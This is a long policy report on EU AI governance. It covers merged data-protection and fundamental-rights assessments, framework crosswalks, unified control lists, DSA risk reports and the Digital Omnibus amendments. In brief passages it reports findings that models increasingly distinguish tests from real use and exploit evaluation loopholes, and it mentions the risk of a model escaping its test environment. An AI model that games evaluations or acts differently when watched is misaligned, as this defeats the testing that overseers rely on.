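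Rating each right separately prevents an average from hiding a serious risk. Suppose a city uses AI to rank applicants for social housing, and the assessor rates each risk as low, medium, high or very high. The system often ranks foreign-born applicants too low, and every applicant goes through it, so the likelihood of discrimination is very high. The severity is also very high, because a family can spend years in temporary housing and that harm can't be undone.

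| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk | If converted to a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Very high | Very high | Very high | 4 |
| Data protection | Medium | Medium | Medium | 2 |
| Freedom of expression | Low | Low | Low | 1 |
| Freedom of movement | Low | Low | Low | 1 |

The average is (4 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 2, so the city could report a "medium" risk. If the assessor added five rights that the system barely affects and rated each low, the average would fall to 13/9, or about 1.4, which rounds to "low", even though the software had not changed. The calculation also treats a very high risk as four times a low one, although the levels only rank risks.

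Managers who oversee dozens of systems may still want a single rating for each, so they know which to deal with first. The highest rating is a better choice than the average. It would put the housing system at "very high", and the manager could see why in the table.

A combined document could also contain findings that seem to conflict. The city might encrypt its records and restrict access so well that the DPIA's security section lists a low remaining risk, while the FRIA lists a very high risk of discrimination. Both could be correct, and it would be easier to see why in one document than in two from different departments. The danger is that somebody copies only the security rating into a summary for the city council.

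### What privacy professionals report

The best recent evidence about everyday practice comes from *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026). The researchers interviewed 26 people in 17 countries who carry out, review or advise on privacy assessments, including lawyers, engineers and data protection officers. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and do not claim that the sample is representative.

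Only five participants said they had carried out a FRIA. Sixteen had not done one or did not know about them, and the other five did not say. The interviews took place between February and April 2025, long before the duty to carry out FRIAs was due to apply. The two participants who named their method both used a Dutch government tool that predates the AI Act. The study is therefore better evidence about DPIAs, and about what professionals expect from FRIAs, than about how Article 27 works.

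Eight participants discussed combining data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) with fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). An Italian privacy lawyer thought that widening a DPIA to cover the FRIA requirements would "save money and time", but cautioned against treating the two assessments as identical. Others worried about "assessment fatigue" as the number of compulsory assessments grows.

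Responsibility was a problem both inside and between organisations. A privacy manager in Brazil said that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". A researcher in Belgium pointed out that the deployer has to write the FRIA but may have little power to make a large provider fix its system. Putting both assessments in one document would not change this. The city in the housing example could record a very high risk of discrimination and still be unable to retrain the model.

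Wairimu and colleagues also asked about merging privacy, security and human rights into one "holistic" assessment. Of the 23 people who discussed this, eight mentioned benefits and 13 mentioned difficulties. A Dutch consultant thought it would help people notice when one risk makes another worse. A British adviser feared a document of "maybe 100 pages", and the Brazilian manager said bringing all the specialists into one room sometimes worked, but not day to day. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that few people or teams can assess all these subjects well.

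Participants described weaknesses in DPIAs that matter to anyone who plans to reuse one. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criteria for judging whether a DPIA was good enough. Six said that organisations don't review DPIAs after completing them, so an old one may describe an earlier version of the system. Eleven said they rarely or never involve the people whose data is at stake. One participant said a good template can ensure that people fill in every field, but not that their answers are correct.

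### The missing joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, which could settle whether one document is enough for both assessments. The EDPB announced in an October 2025 notice, *109th Plenary meeting*, that it was working on them with the AI Office. Shortly afterwards, Andrews reported in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EU institutions' data protection authority, expected them by early 2026.

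That date passed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*, reports that in March 2026 a Commission official promised a draft for public consultation in the coming months and said the Commission would not wait for the EU to finish amending the AI Act. In June the draft was still due "soon", and a final version was possible by the end of the year. By early December, the Commission and the EDPB had apparently not published it.

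Roccia's June account in *A view from Brussels* gives the best indication of what the guidelines will contain. The guidelines could let operators cover a DPIA and a FRIA in one document, while distinguishing the DPIA, which is more general, from the FRIA, which concerns a specific case. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, noted that an organisation that needs a DPIA doesn't necessarily need a FRIA. An organisation that used a combined form for everything would therefore do unnecessary work on many ordinary projects, unless the form let it skip the FRIA, as the Catalan template does.

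The EDPB (2026) has drafted a common DPIA template and consulted on it until June. Once the board finalises it, each data protection authority will either adopt it as its only template or make its national templates compatible with it. This should make DPIAs from different countries easier to reuse, though Wairimu and colleagues doubt that a common template will remove differences in how people judge risk. dpialab, a research group in Brussels, asked the board to coordinate DPIAs better with the assessments under the AI Act. Settling the DPIA template before the joint guidelines would waste work if the guidelines then required a different one.

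### What a combined document has achieved

Combining the assessments probably reduces duplication. Pandit and Rintamäki found a large overlap in the descriptions, and several professionals expected to save time. However, none of these studies measured the hours saved, and teams would save less if they had to rewrite an outdated DPIA before reusing it.

There is less evidence that using a combined document helps people find new risks. Pandit and Rintamäki compared legal requirements, and the reported lesson from the Catalan cases was about shortening the procedure. A useful trial would give several teams the same system with known faults, assign half of them a combined form and half separate forms, and count the faults each team found.

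One team writing both parts would probably produce fewer direct contradictions. The invented welfare agency's DPIA and FRIA contradicted each other about how often its fraud model wrongly flagged people born abroad. A single team would likely have noticed the conflict and rechecked the data. But if the team had copied a mistaken claim from the vendor into a shared description, both parts would have repeated it, and there would have been no contradiction to reveal the error.

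The strongest reason for caution about using one team and one template is that a wrong number in the shared description can affect every later judgment. Essex Police, for example, underestimated how many people its cameras would scan. In a combined EU assessment, a similar underestimate could make the processing look more proportionate in the DPIA and lower the exposure rating in the FRIA.

Using two separate teams protects against errors only if the teams would make different mistakes. If both rely on the provider's instructions, as the welfare agency's FRIA did when it described human oversight, the second document adds little except cost. A small organisation may not have a second team. A participant from Lithuania in the interview study said that a single person handles data protection in 99% of cases.

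A sensible compromise is to use the same facts in both assessments, judge data protection and other rights separately, and have someone outside the team check the facts. A privacy consultant whom Wairimu and colleagues interviewed similarly recommended having people do "sanity checks" on assessments, with periodic audits of the riskiest ones to confirm that they match what the organisation does. At the welfare agency, an outsider who watched a caseworker handle one flag would have seen the payment stop before anyone opened the file.

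## Crosswalks and shared evidence between frameworks

A combined DPIA and FRIA helps an organisation that must carry out both assessments under EU law. Companies that follow guidance from several countries or standards bodies more often use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. A company that has tested its system for bias under American guidance can use one to look up which parts of Singapore's framework the same test might satisfy. Researchers and regulators have also built shared evidence bases, collections of reports or test results that several assessors can use.

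### Tracing a bias test from NIST to AI Verify

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. AI Verify, a testing framework and toolkit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers 11 principles, including fairness, safety and accountability. In October 2023 the two agencies published a crosswalk between the frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as showing how adopting one framework can help a company meet the other's criteria.

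A crosswalk lists, for each requirement in one framework, the items in another that deal with the same subject, at a level of detail its authors choose. The first crosswalk, NIST (2023), uses NIST's 19 broad categories. Bias testing falls under Measure 2, the evaluation of AI systems for "trustworthy characteristics", and the table matches this category to parts of all 11 AI Verify principles. Fairness items appear in 13 of the 19 rows. A company looking up bias testing would learn little except that fairness is relevant to most of the categories.

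The second crosswalk, NIST (2025), is much more precise. It starts from NIST's profile for generative AI, which divides the framework into more than 200 suggested actions. Five of these are in the part of Measure 2 on fairness and bias.

| NIST action | What the company does | Matching AI Verify items |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.11-001 | Runs bias benchmarks on the system's output | Safety 4.1.1 |
| MS-2.11-002 | Compares performance across demographic groups | Fairness 7.2.1 |
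| MS-2.11-003 | Identifies affected groups by talking to communities | Fairness 7.7.1 and two items on societal and environmental wellbeing |
| MS-2.11-004 | Looks for sources of bias in training and test data | Fairness 7.8.1 |
| MS-2.11-005 | Checks how much of the training data is synthetic | Fairness 7.8.1 |

The crosswalk keeps the subject of each action but sometimes changes its heading. It puts bias benchmarks under Safety, so someone who read only the Fairness items would miss them. Nine NIST actions map to Safety 4.1.1, including attacks staged to find security flaws. A company could complete that item for security reasons without running a bias benchmark.

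The table lists only codes, without either framework's wording or any indication of whether a match is full or partial, so it does not show which metric was used. For the second action, NIST suggests several measures of fairness, including demographic parity, which compares selection rates, and equalised odds, which compares error rates. If the invented bank's credit model relied on generative AI, the bank could report the gap between groups in approvals or the gap in wrongful refusals. Both reports would fit the row, and a reader of the completed crosswalk would not know which one the bank had chosen.

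A crosswalk can obscure which group was assessed in the same way. A company that compared men with women and one that compared older with younger applicants could both tick Fairness 7.2.1. Only the second comparison would help the plaintiffs suing Workday over alleged age discrimination.

Neither framework sets a maximum gap between groups, so this match omits no threshold. A similar table that matched the American four-fifths rule to a general fairness item would omit that rule's threshold.

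NIST has a separate action, under Manage, for correcting biased output. The crosswalk matches it to Fairness 7.8.1, the same item that covers looking for bias in the data. A company that has completed 7.8.1 can't tell from the table whether NIST would also expect it to change the model. Both frameworks are voluntary, so nobody would penalise the company for looking for bias without correcting it.

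NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has a similar weakness. One NIST requirement covers safely switching off an AI system that is no longer needed. The crosswalk matches this to the standard's guidance on operating and monitoring a system. An organisation could monitor a fraud model well and still have no plan for the claimants whose cases depend on it when the contract ends.

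### Better matches and missing trials

Some of these losses are avoidable. NIST's guidance on cybersecurity mappings distinguishes a simple crosswalk, which records only that two items are related, from a mapping that records whether one item equals, contains or overlaps with the other. The second kind takes longer to make, but it would show a company that completing Fairness 7.8.1 covers only part of what NIST suggests. Adding columns for the metric and the affected group would also help.

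Crosswalks also go out of date. The 2023 table matched NIST's categories on outside suppliers to AI Verify's item Accountability 9.5. The 2025 table matches none of the corresponding actions to 9.5. Most of those it matches to an Accountability item go to 9.7.1 instead, apparently because Singapore had renumbered or expanded its framework. A company using the old table with the new framework could look up the wrong item.

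Governments and standards bodies have steadily produced crosswalks. NIST (2024) matches its framework to 67 verification items in a guidebook from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA). NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* also lists tables from August 2025 for ISO standards on AI risk management and impact assessment. NIST accepts crosswalks from outside bodies, and its staff review them against a set of requirements, such as not advertising a product.

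There is much less evidence of what companies gain. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reported in 2023 that the first crosswalk would reduce compliance costs, but this was a forecast. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, calls the crosswalk the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another, which is a diplomatic achievement but not evidence that companies benefited. Neither of the two NIST and AI Verify tables reports a trial measuring hours saved or a case in which the comparison exposed a risk that a company had missed.

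### The Unified Control Framework

A crosswalk between two frameworks needs one table, but linking ten frameworks in pairs would need 45. The alternative is to write one list of controls (actions a company takes to manage risk) and match every framework to it. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) did this in *The Unified Control Framework* for Credo AI, which sells AI compliance software.

They first compiled 50 ways an AI system could cause harm from three existing catalogues, by NIST, IBM and researchers at MIT, and sorted them into 15 types. They used Anthropic's Claude to group similar descriptions and had experts review the results. They then wrote at least one control for each risk, more than 100 in total, and merged overlapping controls until 41 remained. Each control addresses about four risks on average, and one of the broadest, a programme of adversarial testing, addresses eight.

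To test the list, Eisenberg and colleagues mapped it to the Colorado AI Act of 2024 and matched 13 of 14 requirements. Their description of the method counts 12 requirements, so the total depends on how they divided up the law. The unmatched requirement was that companies disclose algorithmic discrimination they discover in their own high-risk systems. Eisenberg and colleagues added a 42nd control, a general mechanism for responding to incidents.

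This mapping exposed a gap, although in a list of controls rather than in an AI system. The list was built from risks, and it had plenty of controls for finding bias but none that required a company to tell anyone about it. The new control only partly solves this, because a company can respond to an incident in private and would have to add the disclosure itself.

The framework handles such details through what Eisenberg and colleagues call a configuration, a set of tasks that adapts a general control to a particular law. In their example, New York City's Local Law 144 maps to the control "Establish and apply fairness testing and validation framework", which mentions no particular metric. The control covers the impact ratio, which the law requires, only if someone adds its calculation as a task. The design is sensible, but a precise method for writing configurations is outside the scope of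 their paper. A company that adopted the 42 controls but wrote its tasks carelessly could test for fairness every month without ever calculating the impact ratio.

The control for frontier developers may be the most general. It calls for a safety framework with capability thresholds and limits on deployment. OpenAI's definition of severe harm and California's definition of catastrophic risk would both fit this control, so matching them to it would hide their most important difference, which is that California's threshold is far lower.

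Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did little testing. They validated the controls mainly by interviewing panels of six and seven colleagues. They did not measure how much any control reduces a risk, and nobody had independently checked whether a company that used the framework complied with the law. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a proposal for tracking who makes decisions in an organisation, praises their framework as unusually mature but also objects that a company can map a control to the right regulation while nobody carries it out, as with human review at the invented welfare agency.

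The Colorado test also lost much of its value in May 2026. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) explain in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the state repealed the law before it took effect, so no regulator ever judged a company's controls against it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the replacement drops yearly impact assessments, risk-management programmes and all references to algorithmic discrimination. It focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining adverse ones, correcting data and providing human review.

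The repeal is also an argument for Eisenberg and colleagues' claim that a company can invest in controls now without wasting the effort when laws change. Their list already includes controls for disclosing the use of AI, explaining decisions and hearing appeals, which would all be useful under the new law. A company that had prepared only a Colorado impact assessment would have less to reuse.

### Other unified frameworks

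*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) merges 13 frameworks into a taxonomy with four categories. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for transport systems, combines the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 into twelve controls. A shorter list of categories or controls is easier to manage, but each entry covers more duties that differ from one another.

*UGAF-ITS* also reviews earlier attempts and finds that most had undergone little testing. One synthesis of more than 100 frameworks had no software, no application to a particular field and no quantitative validation. Another project checked its mapping of the AI Act by running queries on a public repository of AI incidents, which is a better test because the incidents come from outside the framework.

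Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) covers the same three instruments. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because its purpose appears on a list. NIST's method measures risk in context, and under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation keeps improving how it manages risk. A credit model can therefore be high-risk in law even when a NIST assessment shows little remaining risk. Dhiman makes the most useful proposal for such conflicts, which is that a company should record all three verdicts and never average them or let a favourable one replace the legal classification.

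This follows the same reasoning as the Catalan template's separate rating for each right, and it would prevent a common mistake. It wouldn't help with two verdicts that really are incompatible, because a register that preserves both can't show which is wrong. Dhiman worked through a medical system and a credit system on paper and leaves trials on real systems to future research. One planned measure is the rate at which the method detects gaps. All these frameworks lack that evidence.

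### When compliance with one law counts under another

A crosswalk has no legal force of its own, but legislators can give compliance with one set of rules a defined effect under another.

According to Dhiman, the original Colorado law let a company use NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a ground for escaping liability that the defendant has to prove. The repeal removed the defence before any court could decide how closely a company had to follow the framework. Byte Back (2026) reports that the new law instead gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, known as a right to cure.

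Lawyers describe how Colorado's new AI law treats regulated industries in almost opposite terms. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the law adds accommodations for insurers, creditors, organisations under federal health privacy law and some others. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that it eliminates conditional exemptions for some federally regulated firms and so brings many more of them into scope. Both can be right, because a bank may fall under the law for the first time and still have an easier way to meet certain duties. A crosswalk that recorded only "special treatment for creditors" would leave the bank unsure whether it had to comply.

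The EU's main mechanism is the harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat the certificate as proof of legal compliance, because the certifier examines how an organisation manages AI, while the Act regulates particular systems. The distinction matters to buyers, who may take a certificate in a brochure as evidence that somebody has tested the product.

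The AI Act also links to the DSA through Recital 118, which is explanatory and has no binding force of its own. It covers AI models that companies embed in very large platforms or search engines. The DSA already requires these companies to manage systemic risks, so under the recital they are presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified.

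This avoids duplicate work, but it depends on the quality of the DSA assessment. X's 2025 report left out Grok. If a regulator had relied on the presumption, the omission could have weakened scrutiny under the AI Act too. The exception offers limited protection here because it applies only to risks that someone has identified. The question will matter to more companies now. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which puts a leading AI product directly under the DSA's yearly assessment (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

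California's SB 53 has a narrower clause. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will report under those federal rules instead. The clause covers only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not satisfy SB 53.

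### Matching California's law to the EU Code

A developer that follows both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice has to work out the overlap for itself. For example, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the internal governance practices that will ensure the company carries out its processes. The Code's Commitment 8 also covers internal governance, and a crosswalk would reasonably put the two in one row.

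But the Code requires much more. According to the European Commission's study of the commitment, a developer must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The developer must also promote a healthy risk culture. A framework that satisfied the study's detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities would probably satisfy California's governance clause, but a framework written for California might not name anyone responsible for the risk of a model escaping its test environment.

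The match therefore works in only one direction, which an ordinary two-column table can't show. This problem is more serious for incident reporting. A row headed "incident reporting" would suggest that the Code's and California's definitions are equivalent, but the Hugging Face break-in, the most important case of the year, met the Code's definition of a serious incident and probably fell outside California's.

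### International reports

Assessors can use a crosswalk, which matches the requirements of different frameworks, to see what to look for. Shared evidence can add test results and examples of harm, which a crosswalk doesn't supply. Two assessors who share evidence may also find that they are describing the same event differently.

The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025 for developers that follow the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, a voluntary code from the G7 countries. Organisations answer the same questions about how they identify risks, govern their AI work, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its first analysis, which covered 20 organisations, found that watermarks and similar tools for tracing AI content were still uncommon outside some large technology firms.

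That finding depended on asking every company the same questions, because companies with nothing to report would have left the subject out if they had described their practices freely. However, the answers are self-reported and mostly describe whole organisations. Readers can use them to see which developers watermark their images, but not to check whether two assessments of the same model agree.

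The *International AI Safety Report* collects research instead of company statements. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. It reviews what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the methods for managing them, and leaves policy recommendations to governments. It found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing before release less reliable.

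This literature review is relevant to almost every assessment of a frontier model, whichever law requires it. A regulator in Brussels and an official in Sacramento can both cite it when they ask a developer how it knows that a model behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Its warning is general, though, and it can suggest which experiments to run but can't replace them. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, for example, the error ran the other way. Claude treated real companies as part of a simulation, and Anthropic had to rerun its own tests to understand why.

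### The DSA Reports Library

The DSA has produced more detailed evidence, because it requires platforms to publish both their own assessments and their auditors' opinions. The first round ran to thousands of pages, which people outside expert circles largely ignored, according to Lawfare. Scott and Jahangir describe the DSA Reports Library, which Tech Policy Press built to make the documents easier to use. It holds risk assessments, audit reports and the companies' responses to audits. Users connect it to an AI assistant, ask questions and receive passages with page references to the originals.

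The library's most useful result for comparing assessments is a disagreement between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI Consulting. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. FTI Consulting rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

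This comes close to a direct contradiction. The company and the auditor considered the same service, legal duty and missing safeguard, but disagreed on whether the company's reasons were good enough. The library made the disagreement easier to find, although both documents were already public. It is still the Commission's job to decide who is right.

Shared numbers are also of limited use when the total is unknown. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that nobody can tell from this how much AI-generated video the platform carried. TikTok would have labelled nearly all of it if there were 80 million such videos, but less than a tenth if there were 800 million.

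The library could also help people find risks that a platform has left out, by showing that a similar platform discusses them. Scott and Jahangir compared 12 services on four topics in this way. However, the search matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use different ones. X's 2026 report uses the term "synthetic intimate imagery", so a search for "deepfake nudes" might find nothing and wrongly suggest that X had ignored the subject. Searching for a product name such as Grok is more reliable, because a company has few other ways to refer to it. Text extraction can also introduce errors, especially in tables and scanned pages.

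Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to platforms' documents, runs a separate collection for risk assessments. It keeps every version of each assessment and records which platforms have not published one. If a company quietly revised a rating after an incident, a reader could still compare the new rating with the original.

Regulators already use the published assessments. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities reviewed them to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks. They publish the results in a yearly report, whose second edition came out in July 2026 (Civility Bureau, *Towards Continuous Intelligence on Online Risks*, 2026). This is the best-documented official use of any evidence base described here. However, the focus on recurrent risks favours those that many companies mention and could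 miss a risk that every company leaves out.

The underlying assessments are also weak, and better search tools can expose their gaps but not fill them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three years of assessments and identified five major gaps. It concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the assessments, in their current form, are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

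### A toolkit for assessing rights on platforms

Platforms can't easily compare their assessments of fundamental rights, because the DSA doesn't prescribe a method. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, offer one. Their toolkit runs in a web browser, keeps the data on the user's device and has eight steps:

1. Check whether the DSA's rules for very large services apply.
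2. Describe the service, its purpose and its provider.
3. Divide it into subsystems, such as the recommendation algorithm and content moderation.
4. List the people each subsystem affects, including those who never use the platform.
5. Decide whether a subsystem interferes with someone's rights and whether the interference is justified.
6. Rate how serious the interference is and what it costs people in wellbeing and money.
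7. Write a report.
8. Draw a diagram that links subsystems to rights.

In the fifth step, the assessor follows the test in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and records whether the interference has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The sixth step covers how severe the interference is, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. The assessor then reports the severity of a risk separately from the strength of the evidence for it. X's 2025 assessment would have been easier to check if it had separated the two, because its low rating for CSAM depended on a favourable grade for safeguards that outsiders couldn't verify.

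Sekwenz and colleagues developed the toolkit through three workshops, with four, 11 and 20 participants. The four participants in the first were experts and co-authors, and about 45% of their comments suggested improvements. The third included people from industry, civil society and one public authority. The workshops tested whether people could understand and criticise the design, but not whether it leads them to the right answer.

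The researchers also simulated a case involving an image editor like Grok's, in which users of X repeatedly create sexualised pictures of a young woman running for office in Austria. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the toolkit several times, each time in a different role, such as the European Commission, a campaign group, an independent auditor or the platform's compliance team.

The simulated assessors largely agreed that the tool interfered seriously with dignity and private life, but they disagreed about discrimination. On a scale where 5 is the worst, the campaign group rated discrimination 5, the academic researcher 4, the Commission 3 and the compliance team 2. The compliance team gave lower ratings for every right except freedom of expression.

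The pattern reversed on financial loss, which the compliance team scored 4 and the auditor 2. Sekwenz and colleagues suspect that the compliance team counted the platform's losses, while the auditor counted the users'. If so, the contradiction is only apparent. A single overall score would have hidden its cause, but the toolkit scores financial loss separately. A simple fix is to change the wording on the form to "financial loss to the people affected".

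The simulation can't establish that real assessors would behave this way. Sekwenz and colleagues say its results are synthetic, not empirical evidence. One AI model produced all the answers, so the compliance team's leniency may reflect only how the model portrays compliance teams. Testing this properly would mean giving the same case to people who do these jobs and checking whether the toolkit helps them find the source of their disagreements. The researchers leave tests in real audits to future work.

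The toolkit would probably have helped X notice Grok, because the third step asks for a list of subsystems and the fourth asks about people who don't use the service. But Grok's own website and app fell outside the DSA, so an assessor who followed the instructions would have stopped at the first step and never examined the images people made with them.

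## The EU Digital Omnibus and the case for fewer assessments

Crosswalks and shared evidence leave every assessment duty in place, but the European Commission has also tried to cut the duties. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the promised saving as €5 billion by 2029. The AI Act amendments became law in July 2026, but the EU is still negotiating the GDPR amendments.

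### Later deadlines and fewer overlaps

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Omnibus on AI, mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cobalt, duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, including the FRIA, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

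Older systems get more time. A manufacturer may keep selling new units of a design that was on the market before the deadline, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that starts using a fraud model in 2027 might not have to write a FRIA for it until the summer of 2030.

Several changes deal with overlaps. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product safety law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties. This applies only to AI in regulated products, and the overall level of protection must not fall. The Commission cannot limit the FRIA duty this way. AI in machinery moves almost entirely from the AI Act to machinery law, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. A maker of factory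 robots would then follow one set of rules instead of two similar ones.

The Omnibus also rewrites Article 27(4), dropping the unclear wording that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. The new text expressly allows a deployer to cross-reference the DPIA in the FRIA or include passages from it, and the AI Office's questionnaire must allow this. The deployer must still carry out a FRIA, and the text does not require the market surveillance authority to accept a borrowed passage as adequate.

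The AI Office becomes the only supervisor under the AI Act for AI systems built into very large platforms. A recital calls the platform's DSA risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system, though the AI Office can still investigate later. This approach spares platforms some work but, like the presumption in Recital 118, depends on how complete the DSA report is.

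### The nudification ban

The same regulation added a ban to the AI Act that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make such images.

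A company can't defend a banned system by arguing that its benefits outweigh the harm. But somebody still has to judge whether a general image editor's safeguards are adequate, and that takes the same evidence as a good risk assessment, such as how often users can bypass the filters.

The ban is also narrower than its nickname suggests. It covers pictures that expose genitals, buttocks or female breasts, or that show sexually explicit activity. A recital excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity that reveal no intimate parts. A photograph of a stranger, edited to show her in an ordinary bikini, is a common request to Grok and would usually fall outside the ban, but the company's DPIA would still have to deal with it.

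### The GDPR proposals and incident reporting

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its position on the data protection proposals on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the governments agreed to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. A narrower definition would have taken some data outside the GDPR, so the duty to carry out a DPIA would no longer have applied to it.

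The governments rejected a single EU reporting point for incidents. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want one entry point in each country, an EU-level information point and more harmonised notification across borders. A company with customers in one country would still report in one place, but one whose breach affects ten countries might have to deal with several entry points, depending on the final cross-border rules.

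Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. *Ranking* (2026), from the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments MEPs have tabled on the GDPR and the cookie rules. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament has paused its talks because of a dispute inside its largest group, the EPP.

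The package has few enthusiastic supporters. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the changes too slow and digital rights groups think they go too far. The Swedish employers complain in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the data proposals have moved in entirely the wrong direction. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published in November, a coalition that includes LDH, the French human rights league, urges legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

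### The case for simplifying

Supporters of simplification argue that overlapping duties waste effort and can lead authorities to give a company conflicting orders. Legislators took up this concern in the Omnibus on AI, which calls on authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendments as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

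The most detailed version of the argument is *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the Parliament's industry committee. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find that most of the EU's digital duties are reasonable on their own but become duplicative, inconsistent or unclear when they apply to the same company at once. They expect small European firms to suffer most, because large foreign ones can more easily absorb the cost.

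Their best example is a public authority that buys software to screen job applicants. It writes a DPIA and a FRIA, and then the provider updates the software in a way that changes its behavior. The provider must check again that the product complies with the AI Act, but it is unclear whether the authority must redo its assessments. If every customer redoes them, they duplicate each other's work and may reach different conclusions about the same update, but if none does, their assessments will soon be out of date.

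Graux and colleagues also warn that a data protection authority and an AI supervisor could investigate the same conduct and impose inconsistent remedies. This is still a prediction. Their chapter on the GDPR cites no case in which it has happened, which is understandable because the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

The evidence on cost is thin too. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission proposed the package without a comprehensive impact assessment. The €5 billion is therefore what the Commission hoped to save, and it is hard to work out how much of it would come from cutting duplicated assessments. Berjon agrees in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that EU rules have grown complex faster than they have delivered value, but finds that only a few of the data proposals simplify anything and that a larger number would work against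 the Commission's aims.

### The case for separate duties

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave the main official reply in January 2026, in their Joint Opinion 1/2026. They supported the aim of simplifying the AI Act but insisted that this must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. The law firm Reed Smith lists their objections, and a comparison with the final regulation shows that the legislators accepted several of them.

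| Commission's proposal | Data protection bodies' advice | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Allow sensitive data in bias tests where "necessary" | Restore "strictly necessary" | Restored |
| End registration of listed systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Keep it | Kept, with fewer details to fill in |
| Replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy with official encouragement | Keep the duty | Kept, but without any required level of literacy |
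| Postpone the high-risk duties, with a movable deadline | Keep the delay short and the law certain | Fixed dates, with the full delay |

The two bodies thought that dropping registration would save little, and warned that companies would have a reason to claim the exemption too readily if nobody could see that they had done so. The final law keeps the public entry but shortens the form, which suggests that legislators can often cut paperwork without removing the check it supports.

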